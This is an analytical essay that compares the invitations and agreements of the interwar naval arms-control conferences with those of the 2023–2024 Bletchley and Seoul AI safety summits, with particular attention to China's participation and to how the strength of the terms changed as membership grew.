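China accepted its invitation "on a footing of equality", and Willoughby reports that it would probably have stayed away without an assurance of equal status. That status had some legal force because a treaty needed unanimous consent. If any one of the powers concerned refused to drop its objection to a proposal, the proposal usually failed. The same rule let any of the other eight powers block what China wanted.

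China could defend its position by objecting. In January 1922, the Americans proposed an international committee in Harbin to oversee the railway's finances and security. At first, only the Chinese member opposed it, arguing that Chinese police already guarded the line. By 2 February, the Japanese and French delegates had joined him in a compromise that left the committee out. Hattori thinks Japan was mainly trying to keep the Americans out of Manchuria, so it isn't clear whether China could have held out alone.

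Changing existing arrangements was much harder. China came with ten proposals, including an end to foreign limits on its political, judicial and administrative freedom. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted a shorter set of principles in which the powers promised to respect China's sovereignty, territory and administrative integrity. When the Japanese delegate Tomosaburo Kato asked whether this would affect the powers' existing interests, Root assured him it would not affect privileges China had already granted.

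In January Hughes tried to go further by proposing a Board of Reference, to which any country, including China, could complain if it thought another country's interests in China violated equal commercial opportunity. Shidehara wanted the board to consider only rights that China granted in future. Britain, France and Italy supported him, and the conference removed the clause that would have let the board examine existing ones. Alfred Sze, the chief Chinese delegate, had welcomed the plan, but his formal equality was of little use when four of the great powers wanted to keep the rights they already had.

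| Chinese aim | Result at Washington |
|---|---|
| Respect for its sovereignty and territory | A treaty signed by all nine powers, which left existing foreign privileges in place |
| Return of Shandong, which Japan had taken from Germany in 1914 | Japan agreed to withdraw its troops, and China would pay for the railway over 15 years |
| Control of its own customs duties | A higher tariff and a promise of further talks, but no control |
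| An end to foreign courts on its soil | A commission to study the question |
| Return of leased territories | Britain and France offered to return one each; Japan kept the Kwantung Peninsula |
| Revision of the 1915 treaties that followed Japan's "Twenty-One Demands" | Limited Japanese concessions, with the treaties still in force |

Shandong was the most important of these to China, which had refused to sign the Versailles Treaty because of it. Beijing hoped the whole conference would take up the dispute, but Japan refused, and the two governments negotiated outside it with British and American observers. Hughes and Balfour finally backed terms more favourable to Japan than an earlier compromise, with the repayment period lengthened from 12 years to 15. Japanese officials would run the railway's traffic and accounts departments during that period. Balfour told the British minister in Beijing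 to urge acceptance "most strongly". Salmond wrote soon afterwards that the settlement satisfied both sides, but Hattori quotes the Chinese foreign minister's protest that it "would not satisfy our national aspirations".

Attending the Washington conference helped China recover Shandong, which it had failed to get back at Versailles. But the recovery came through pressure from two great powers, on China as well as Japan, rather than through China's vote. The conference's broader membership gave China a hearing and some protection against new demands, but did much less to remove old ones.

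### Geneva and London

The later conferences had a single subject and brought back the five naval powers. The Washington treaty made attendance in 1921 a reason to be invited later, because it required the United States to call all five together after eight years and required all five to meet within a year if any of them gave notice to end the treaty.

| Conference | Source of the invitations | Invited besides the host | Declined |
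|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 20 June – 4 August 1927 | United States | Britain, Japan, France, Italy | France, Italy |
| London, January – April 1930 | Britain, after agreeing the text with the United States | United States, Japan, France, Italy | None |
| London, December 1935 – March 1936 | Britain | United States, Japan, France, Italy | None, though Japan left in January |

The United States invited the other powers to the Geneva conference, although the delegates met on neutral ground. The American record is titled *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament* because only Britain and Japan accepted. France declined because it wanted the League of Nations to settle limits on naval, land and air forces together. Italy declined on similar grounds and added that a limit on its navy carried special risks because it depended on sea routes through Gibraltar, Suez and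 the Dardanelles.

In October 1929, Britain took more care to settle matters before inviting anyone. The foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, formally invited the United States, France, Italy and Japan to the 1930 conference. Time mocked this as a pretence because the text of the invitations had come from Washington, where the British prime minister was visiting President Hoover. France, Italy and Japan received a proposal on which the two largest naval powers had already agreed.

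Britain used the same method before the last conference. By 1934 it had invited the United States to preliminary talks, and Cordell Hull, then secretary of state, wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* that he assumed Japan had received a similar invitation. Hughes had refused to let Britain hold this sort of preparatory meeting in 1921. The formal invitation came in October 1935, after bilateral talks among the powers that had signed the earlier naval treaties, and Bingham, the American ambassador in London, forwarded it to Washington.

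By then the old grounds for excluding Germany and Russia had largely gone. The United States had recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, and in June 1935 Britain had agreed that Germany could build a fleet up to 35% the size of its own, well beyond the Versailles limits. Britain still invited neither Germany nor the Soviet Union to London, because it chose the participants from the signatories of treaties that neither country had been able to join.

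Governments were candidates for a seat if they had a substantial fleet or an interest in the Far East, and the host decided which fleets and interests counted. Hughes accepted Belgian railways as an interest but not Russia's Pacific coast. He also kept immigration off the agenda as a domestic matter, although American treatment of Japanese immigrants was a serious grievance in Tokyo. He had less freedom with governments whose ships he needed to limit. He asked the four main powers for their consent before adding Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, and he could not make Japan discuss Shandong as part of the conference.

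## What the naval powers agreed as the number of signatories changed

Between 1921 and 1936, the naval powers signed agreements that had three, four, five or nine parties. In 1930 they signed one treaty whose different parts applied to different groups of states. The table applies the four questions to each agreement and adds the League of Nations' general disarmament conference for contrast.

| Text | Parties | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Deadline? | Can others check? |
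|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty on Pacific islands, 1921 | 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Five-Power naval treaty, 1922 | 5 | Yes | Yes, fleet totals and ship sizes | Yes | Partly, through notices |
| Nine-Power Treaty on China, 1922 | 9 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Geneva Naval Conference, 1927 | 3 | No treaty | – | – | – |
| London 1930, quotas for auxiliary ships | 3 | Yes | Yes, fleet totals | Yes | Partly, through notices |
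| London 1930, battleship pause and submarine sizes | 5 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Partly, through notices |
| London 1930, rules for submarine attacks | 5, open to all | Yes | A rule of conduct, with no figures | No, permanent | No |
| London 1936 | 3 | Yes | Yes, ship sizes but no totals | Yes | Partly, through advance notices |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | 59 attended | No treaty | – | – | – |

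### Unequal battle fleets and the dispute over submarines

The Five-Power Treaty (printed in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists by name the capital ships each power could keep. The British Empire kept 22, the United States 18, and Japan, France and Italy 10 each. The British Empire, the United States and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including those under construction. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, ammunition and fire-control gear, and of either its engines or its side armour. Within eighteen months they had to sink it or break it up, though each navy could keep one as a target. No power could start a new capital ship before November 1931, apart from a few listed exceptions.

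The treaty provided for no inspectors. It required each government only to tell the others which ships it was replacing, when it laid each keel, and the new ship's displacement and main dimensions. This was probably enough for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. The U.S. Naval Institute's history of the conferences reports that navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, is more critical, because Britain and the United States turned some condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. The treaty allowed each power two such conversions.

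The naval powers accepted unequal quotas partly because the quotas stayed close to what each navy already had. Kansas State University's account describes an American "stop now" plan that froze the three largest battle fleets at their existing strength. According to *1921-1922 Washington Naval Conference*, Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, the US Navy wanted to hold it to 50%, and they settled on 60%.

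In return, Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted to scrap, and the three Pacific powers agreed not to strengthen their bases on most of their Pacific islands. The limit on bases led senior US naval officers to conclude that they could no longer protect the Philippines. American code-breakers were reading Japan's cables during the talks, which allowed the US to confirm what it would take for Japan to accept 60%. Negotiators usually have to guess how far the other side will go, so reading the cables removed one of the main obstacles to unequal terms.

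France and Italy gave up much less under the Five-Power Treaty. The other three powers had to cut their fleets immediately, while France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships at once and faced limits that applied only later. France's ten ships came to about 221,000 metric tons, well above its eventual limit of 175,000 tons, but it had to come down to that limit only as it replaced old ships.

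The same five delegations could not agree on submarines. France insisted on the right to 90,000 tons of them. Britain relied on cruisers and destroyers to protect it against submarines, so it refused to limit those ships either. Fanning thinks only an American guarantee of French security could have resolved the dispute, and the United States would not give one.

Different quotas for different countries did not help here, because France's allowance affected how many ships Britain thought it needed. The earlier example of states A to E assumed that each state could decide on its own cut regardless of the others' allowances. A treaty without France would not have solved the problem either, since France would still have had its submarines.

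Hughes fell back on a uniform limit. No warship other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but navies could build as many of these smaller ships as they wanted. The limit constrained navies very little, since Britain's large *Hawkins*-class cruisers displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, and American planners had already recommended cruisers of 10,000 tons. Navies soon built up to the limit. By 1927, Time counted 14 of the new heavy cruisers for Britain, 4 for Japan, 3 for France and 2 each for Italy and the United States, including ships under construction.

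### General promises about China

In the Nine-Power Treaty, the eight powers other than China promised to respect China's sovereignty and territory, to let it develop a stable government, and not to seek special rights at the expense of other friendly countries. China promised fair treatment for all on its railways. These were legal duties, but the text in ibiblio's *Treaty Series No. 723* (1922) contains no figures, dates or procedure for judging a complaint. If one party thought a situation called for applying the treaty, the parties concerned owed each other "full and frank communication", and the treaty required nothing more of the other signatories when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931.

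The clause on special rights repeated a promise Japan had already made to the United States in secret. Hughes put the wording of that promise into the draft without telling anyone, according to his own account, which Henry Stimson, a later secretary of state, recorded.

The subject of the Nine-Power Treaty seems to explain its weak terms better than the number of signatories does. The Four-Power Treaty was no stronger: its members agreed to hold a conference if a dispute over the Pacific arose and diplomacy failed. Japan, Britain, France and Italy had weakened the proposed Board of Reference for China, yet all four also signed the strict naval treaty. Respect for China's "administrative integrity" could not be measured in the way that battleships could be counted, and the great powers had privileges in China that they did not want an outside body to examine.

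The China treaty's wider membership may have delayed it. Both treaties needed ratification by every signatory before they could take effect, which took eighteen months for the naval treaty and three and a half years for the China treaty. The signatories also undertook to invite other states to join the China treaty, but only those whose governments they recognised, which still excluded Soviet Russia.

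### Three parties and no treaty at Geneva

The Geneva conference of 1927 is the main counterexample to the view that a small group is enough. Only the United States, Britain and Japan negotiated there, but they failed to limit auxiliary ships because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser.

The Americans proposed applying the Washington ratio to the total tonnage of each type of ship. For cruisers, they suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British would accept the ratio for heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns. They wanted future cruisers to be no larger than 7,500 tons, with 6-inch guns, and did not want a ratio to limit how many of these they could have.

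Each side's position suited its geography. The US Navy had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large ships that could cross it without refuelling. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade. Britain's Admiral Jellicoe assigned 25 of them to the battle fleet and 45 to the trade routes. About 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles of route. Fanning points out that Jellicoe also admitted the cruisers could not stop every raider, so his figures did not show why 70 was the right number. Britain also had dozens of merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in wartime, which gave it another reason to prefer 6-inch guns as the standard.

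The Americans later raised their maximum to 400,000 tons. If Britain had used 150,000 of that on the 15 heavy cruisers it wanted, it would have had 250,000 left for 55 light ones, or about 4,500 tons each. At the 7,500 tons Britain proposed, they would have needed 412,500 tons. Britain wanted many small ships, so it was better served by equal numbers of heavy cruisers and no limit on light ones, while equal tonnage suited a navy that wanted a few large ships. William Bridgeman, the British navy minister, accepted parity in cruisers at one point, but the cabinet withdrew the offer for light cruisers.

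The delegates did agree that ordinary destroyers would displace no more than 1,500 tons and submarines no more than 1,800. But the Americans and Japanese would not give totals for destroyers until they had settled the cruiser question.

The sharpest disagreement at Geneva was between Britain and the United States, the two countries least likely to fight each other. In July, British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that would have allowed Britain and the United States each 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States could each have had 12 heavy cruisers, and Japan 8. The Americans rejected the compromise, and few ministers in London liked it either.

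The Spectator (1927), a British weekly, blamed the Americans for insisting on total tonnage. Fanning's explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for the success at Washington. In 1921 the United States had a large battleship programme to give up in exchange for concessions, but in 1927 it had hardly begun to build modern cruisers, so it had little to offer. Hughes had also kept the admirals subordinate at Washington, whereas naval officers dominated the Geneva talks. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that no president or prime minister had staked much on success at Geneva. An American shipbuilders' lobbyist went there to stir up the press against Britain, but Fanning doubts that he made much difference.

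Although France and Italy were absent, the other three powers still had to consider them. Bridgeman told the conference that any agreement would have to satisfy both countries, and Time reported that no serious limit on submarines was possible without them. During the talks, the Americans said they would accept an escape clause in case outsiders built up their navies, an idea that came up again in 1930.

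### London 1930: one treaty, three levels of membership

Before the London conference, Britain and the United States negotiated over cruisers between themselves. In 1929 they agreed on a limit of 50 cruisers and 339,000 tons but left open how many could be heavy, according to *The Geneva Naval Conference, 1927*, an account by State Department historians. This was a large concession by Britain, which had asked for 70 cruisers two years earlier. The conference then set separate quotas for each type of ship.

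| Tonnage allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The Americans received more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones, so neither had to accept the other's view of which type was more useful. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* recounts that President Hoover's government had hoped to find a "yardstick" for comparing the two types, but none appeared. The treaty did include a rough exchange rate, which allowed the United States to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy ones. If it had exchanged all three, its cruiser total would have been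 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's.

The negotiators also adjusted when ships would be completed. Japan wanted 70% of American strength and got an overall quota of 69.75% for auxiliary ships. Its quota for heavy cruisers was only about 60%, but the Americans agreed to delay finishing their last three, and the final one was not due until 1938. Japan would therefore have about 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935, just before the next conference. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the result.

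France and Italy did not accept these quotas, because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. The other three powers adopted the quotas without them. All five signed a pause in battleship building until the end of 1936 and a limit of 2,000 tons on most submarines, but both provisions made exceptions for reluctant members. France and Italy could still build the replacement battleships that the Washington treaty had allowed them to start in 1927 and 1929, and France could keep a submarine of 2,880 tons. The signatories invited all other powers to accept one part of the treaty, which had no quotas and required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

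Within this treaty, terms became weaker as the intended membership grew. The trade-off predicts this pattern, but the terms also covered different subjects, and a tonnage figure has no obvious place in a rule about saving crews. The treaty took effect once the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan had ratified it, so neither France nor Italy could delay the quotas by refusing to sign or ratify. Gilligan's model, in which one refusal blocks everyone, does not describe this arrangement.

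France and Italy could still affect the quotas from outside, through the escalator clause in Article 21. If France built more submarines, for example, and Britain decided that it needed another 15,000 tons of destroyers (10% of its quota), Britain would have to tell the United States and Japan how much it was adding and why, but it would not need their permission. The United States could then add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550 to preserve the ratio between the three navies, even if French submarines did not worry them.

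This gave the parties a way to respond to an outsider's shipbuilding without leaving the treaty, which probably made strict quotas easier to accept. But each party could judge for itself whether that shipbuilding threatened it, so the limits depended on the restraint of countries that had not accepted them.

Germany's *Deutschland* class put similar pressure on the battleship limits. The Versailles Treaty barred Germany from having battleships of more than 10,000 tons, and Fanning notes that German experiments with a fast, heavily armed ship of that size were worrying American naval planners by 1927. Germany laid down the first of these "pocket battleships", with 11-inch guns, in 1929. The Washington treaty defined any warship with guns above 8 inches as a capital ship. A signatory would have had to count such ships against its battleship quota, but Germany had no quota. France responded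 with the much larger *Dunkerque*, begun in 1932, and Italy responded to France with two battleships in 1934. The exception in the 1930 treaty allowed both countries to build these ships while Britain, the United States and Japan were still observing the pause.

### London 1936: fewer parties and looser totals

Any party to the Washington treaty could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934. At the London conference a year later, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936. Italy, then under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia, did not sign the resulting treaty either, leaving the United States, Britain and France as signatories.

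| | Earlier treaties | London 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage | Quotas for capital ships, carriers and, for three powers, auxiliary ships | None |
| Guns on capital ships | 16 inches | 14 inches, or 16 if any Washington signatory did not agree |
| Size of an aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, with some exceptions | 23,000 tons |
| Size of a new cruiser | 10,000 tons | 8,000 tons until 1943 |
| Notice of a new ship | Prompt notice, or within a month of laying the keel | At least four months before laying the keel |

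Japan does not seem to have been holding the others back, because the terms they adopted after it left were not stricter overall. They reduced the permitted size of carriers and cruisers, but they dropped the limit on total tonnage, the most important limit in the earlier treaties. If an outsider's ship exceeded the remaining limits, any party that considered itself threatened by it could notify the others, consult them for three months, and then depart from the limits.

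The rule on battleship guns shows most directly how Japan, as an outsider, affected the terms. The three signatories would accept a 14-inch limit only if every Washington signatory agreed to it by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The signatories later raised the displacement limit too, after what Navy General Board, a naval history site, calls "diplomatic gyrations".

Japan's departure does not explain all of this loosening. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that by the mid-1930s governments had begun to see shipbuilding as a way to revive their economies. Congress had already approved more than a hundred new ships. Britain and the United States might have had little interest in tight limits on total fleet size even if Japan had stayed.

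Governments could check each other's shipbuilding better as the limits on it weakened. They had to exchange their building programmes every year and give four months' notice of each ship. If a government made an important change to a design before laying the keel, it had to send the new details and wait another four months. Advance notice was easier to accept than a quota because it did not stop anyone from building a larger fleet. Britain also made separate naval limitation treaties with other European countries.

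### The World Disarmament Conference

The League of Nations' general disarmament conference met in Geneva from 1932 to 1934. According to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Conferences*, fifty-nine nations took part and concentrated on land weapons. The United States proposed abolishing all offensive armaments, but the conference ended without a treaty.

The central dispute was between Germany and France, although this looks like the failure that critics of large forums would expect. The Versailles Treaty had disarmed Germany and presented this as a first step towards limits for everyone. Germany now demanded equality, which meant that either France had to disarm or Germany could rearm. France feared a stronger Germany and wanted security first. In 1932, Germany refused to take part unless the others conceded equality. The State Department's index to its diplomatic papers lists Franco-German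 talks and then a meeting of five powers that December to bring Germany back.

The five powers agreed on a statement recognising Germany's equal rights within a system of security for all, and Germany returned to the conference. The small meeting did not settle the disagreement over armies. Hitler came to power the following month, and Germany left for good in October 1933.

The London conference of 1935–36 ended in much the same way, although only five states attended. Japan demanded equality and left when the stronger naval powers refused. Fifty-four fewer delegations therefore probably would not have saved the talks at Geneva. The wide agenda there may have done more damage than the number of delegations, since each government's position on armies depended on its neighbours, its frontiers and the guarantees it could get from allies.

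Wide membership did make one difference, because a general conference could not avoid the German question by leaving Germany out, as the naval conferences had. But excluding Germany would not have produced a useful treaty on land forces either, because France would hardly have reduced its army while its most dangerous neighbour was free to rearm.

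## Who was invited to the Bletchley and Seoul summits

In September 2023, two months before the first AI summit, Britain began sounding out governments about it. At that stage, it promised only to bring together "key countries", along with leading technology organisations, academics and civil society. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, wrote that the 100 or so places would go in roughly equal parts to ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics and civil society. He said this meant "very tough choices about invitations", DIGIT reported. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

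The official list of confirmed attendees, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the host.

| Region | Governments at Bletchley |
|---|---|
| Europe | Britain (host), France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
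| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

The European Commission represented the EU and was one of seven multilateral organisations on the list. The list also included 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. In total, it named 120 governments and organisations besides the host, so the summit would have exceeded its planned size even if each had sent one person.

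### The test for an invitation

Officials described the criteria for invitation in several ways. The UK government's introduction to the event referred to a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of "the countries most advanced in using" AI (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Both descriptions fit the United States and China better than Rwanda. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, gave a different reason for the wider list. He told reporters that if the summit had included only "Euro-Atlantic and China", "we would miss stuff" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). Afterwards, a minister told the UK Parliament that the 28 governments represented both the leaders in AI development and a majority of the world's population and economy.

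Britain therefore seems to have invited some countries because they mattered to AI and others so that every region was represented. The regional test was loose, and only one Latin American government came. In late October, UKTN expected South Africa to attend, but it is not on the final list. Six of the EU's 27 members attended, the same six that had reportedly received invitations by 7 September.

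Russia and Taiwan were absent. Taiwan would have been hard to leave out if importance to AI had been the only test, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Britain does not recognise it as a state. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2024 whether the government would support Taiwan's participation in future summits, the minister replied that Britain looked for ways to engage with it "in the margins of international events" (Alton 2024, *Taiwan*). Recognition had also decided which Chinese government attended the Washington conference in 1921, and it kept both Russian delegations out.

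### The dispute over China

The invitation to China was the most controversial. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him a week before the summit asking him to withdraw it. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She wrote that the same concerns had helped persuade Britain in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than China. She also thought a deal would be worthless, since "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed to" at such a summit. A South China Morning Post opinion article quoted this line but defended the invitation.

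Sunak replied in his speech of 26 October that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered the security objection more directly, saying in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the talks would cover safety and not technical advances, which Britain would not want to share "with anybody but our allies".

Berry's distinction answers much of Truss's case. Huawei's equipment would have given a Chinese company a place inside British networks, whereas a discussion of risks gave China little it could misuse. Truss's prediction that China would ignore its promises is harder to assess, because the declaration contained nothing specific enough to break. At the end of the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought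 it would never agree had been wrong. China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it could not show whether Truss was right.

Outside experts disagreed mostly about how much inviting China could achieve. Henshall (2023) interviewed several of them for Time in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, thought it was important for China to attend because it was one of the two main countries developing frontier models. Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without repairing their wider relations. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

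Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected much less. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which Drexel described as close to economic war. He added that American diplomats often complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change. But he also suggested that China might favour strict international safety rules if it concluded that it could not keep up, because those rules would slow the Americans down. If so, China's support would depend more on how far behind it thought it was than on which meetings it attended.

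China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation called for more representation of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who led the delegation, said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took this as a reference to the chip restrictions, so China's complaint was probably as much about access to technology as about seats at meetings.

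Britain did not leave the choice of Chinese guests entirely to Beijing. Clifford visited China before the summit and told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that the organisers had tried to invite a range of people from China's government, companies and universities. The final list included the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He was surprised by how closely the risks that people in China wanted to discuss, such as AI systems that copy themselves, matched those discussed by Western safety researchers.

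### Two rooms on the second day

On the first day, 1 November, Wu spoke on the same stage as the American commerce secretary, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration with everyone else. Accounts of the second day conflict. Kinnard reported for the Associated Press that China did not attend. But China's science ministry told Reuters the next day that Wu had been at a ministerial meeting, although he was not in the official handshakes or group photograph. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary from the University of Southampton, placed him in closed-door meetings of government leaders.

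The programme helps reconcile these reports. According to the UK government, Sunak would meet a small group of governments, companies and experts on the second day while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, reconvened her "international counterparts". British ministers chaired three other roundtables that day, including two on next steps for collaboration, but the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) do not list their attendees.

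Wu most likely attended the ministers' meetings, not Sunak's. He was a vice minister, and his ministry described the meeting he attended as ministerial. Donelan's roundtable discussed a scientific report on AI risks and asked countries to nominate experts to advise on it, and Sunak announced that day that every country had agreed to do so. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, also describes the ministerial meeting as the only one to which Britain invited China. This evidence falls just short of proof, and the British government refused to discuss individual countries' attendance.

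Sunak's sessions are better documented. The National (2023) reported beforehand that he would meet representatives of the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online, and that the companies would join a second session. The resulting statement on safety testing lists ten states, the EU and ten companies, but no Chinese participant.

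The ten states were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Technical importance does not explain this choice. Eight of the companies were American, one was French (Mistral) and one was British (Google DeepMind), so seven of the ten states had no company of their own in the group. China was left out, although it had brought two large AI developers to Bletchley. The British government called the participants "like-minded", and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

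Reuters mentioned other possible reasons for keeping Wu out of sight, including his junior rank and a wish to present a united front, since China had not backed the testing agreement. China's ministry declined to explain why it had not, so it is unclear whether China rejected the agreement or never had the chance to join it.

### Complaints about who was missing

Trade unions and civil society organisations widely criticised the summit as a "missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. They objected in part to its focus on speculative future risks at the expense of existing harms.

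The attendee list includes no trade unions. It includes several organisations known for studying present-day harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the organisers had not excluded that point of view. Geographic representation was weaker, as about three-quarters of the academic and civil society bodies were British or American. UKTN counted 20 of the 40 industry participants as headquartered in the United States.

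The government replied that a useful discussion had to be small and that it had consulted more widely beforehand. It organised four official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society, and ministers and officials took questions from the public on social media. It also argued that other international bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses, so the summit should not duplicate their work.

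The consultation gave outsiders little power over the agenda. The government said the four events would feed directly into its planning, but it had published the summit's five objectives in early September, before any of the events took place. By the time techUK and the Royal Society held their events, on 17 and 25 October, the programme was also public. Participants still discussed some of the critics' concerns at the summit. One roundtable on the first day covered bias, election disruption and inequality, and the chair's summary records many calls to tackle current harms alongside future ones.

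### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was much smaller than the first, and CSIS notes that the organisers called it a "mini summit". Civil society lost far more places than governments or companies did, according to the official lists.

| Listed participants | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
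| Academic and civil society bodies | 46 | 9 |
| Companies and industry groups | 40 | 18 |

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session online on the first day of the Seoul summit. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU endorsed its texts. Exactly the same governments had backed the testing statement at Bletchley, so Sunak's inner group, which did not include China, had lasted beyond one meeting.

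Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 states and the EU. It includes Chile and Mexico, which were not in the Bletchley Declaration, but omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were.

The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) included most of the leading American developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Mistral came from France, Cohere from Canada, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Tencent from China. Samsung, LG, Naver and SK Telecom came from South Korea, the host country. Several of the companies signed their own safety pledges at the summit.

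China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement. The British list of 20 participating governments includes China, and Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, also named it among the 19 countries present. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed ministerial and business statements in Seoul, but China is not among the states named in the official ministerial text. It was the only government on the British list missing from the statement. Eight states that were not on the list, including Indonesia, Kenya and Mexico, endorsed the statement.

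| Session | Governments | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, first day | 28 states and the EU | Attended and endorsed the declaration |
| Bletchley, ministers' meetings | No published list | Probably attended |
| Bletchley, Sunak's sessions | 10 states and the EU backed the testing statement | Not among them |
| Seoul, leaders | The same 10 states and the EU | Not among them |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 states and the EU endorsed the statement | Attended but did not endorse it |

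### The British method and the American one

Both Hughes in 1921 and Sunak in 2023 used a small group for the more demanding business and a larger one for general principles. Hughes wrote the division into the invitations, so China knew about it before accepting. Britain was less open about the division at Bletchley. It had said that the prime minister would meet a small group, but it would not say afterwards whether China had attended anything on the second day.

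Hughes and Sunak also chose their inner groups differently. Hughes started from the wartime alliance, which included Japan, the rival whose shipbuilding most worried the US Navy. American officials distrusted Japan enough to read its cables, but they included it in the naval talks because a treaty without it would have been useless. Sunak's inner group left out China, which American officials saw as their main competitor in AI. China took part in the general discussion in 2023 but not the smaller one, much as it had in 1921. Hughes excluded Soviet Russia from both discussions in 1921 and offered to look after its interests himself.

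Leaving China out mattered less for the inner group's aim of testing models, because governments can test their own companies' models without Chinese consent and would have reason to keep some of the results from a rival. China's absence would matter more for a limit on how fast or how far companies develop AI, because American developers could object that their Chinese competitors were free to carry on. Sunak's group lacked the member it most needed for such a limit, and the wider meeting, which included China, was not trying to agree on one.

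## What the AI summits agreed as they grew

Governments endorsed five main texts at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Twenty-eight states supported the first text, and nearly 90 supported the last. Many of the same governments supported both, which makes the series a useful test of how broader membership affects an agreement. None of the five texts is legally binding, and the four questions have nearly the same answers for each. The table therefore also records whether governments named severe risks, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

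| Text | Endorsed by | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Deadline? | Can others check? | Severe risks named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No | No | No | No | Yes |
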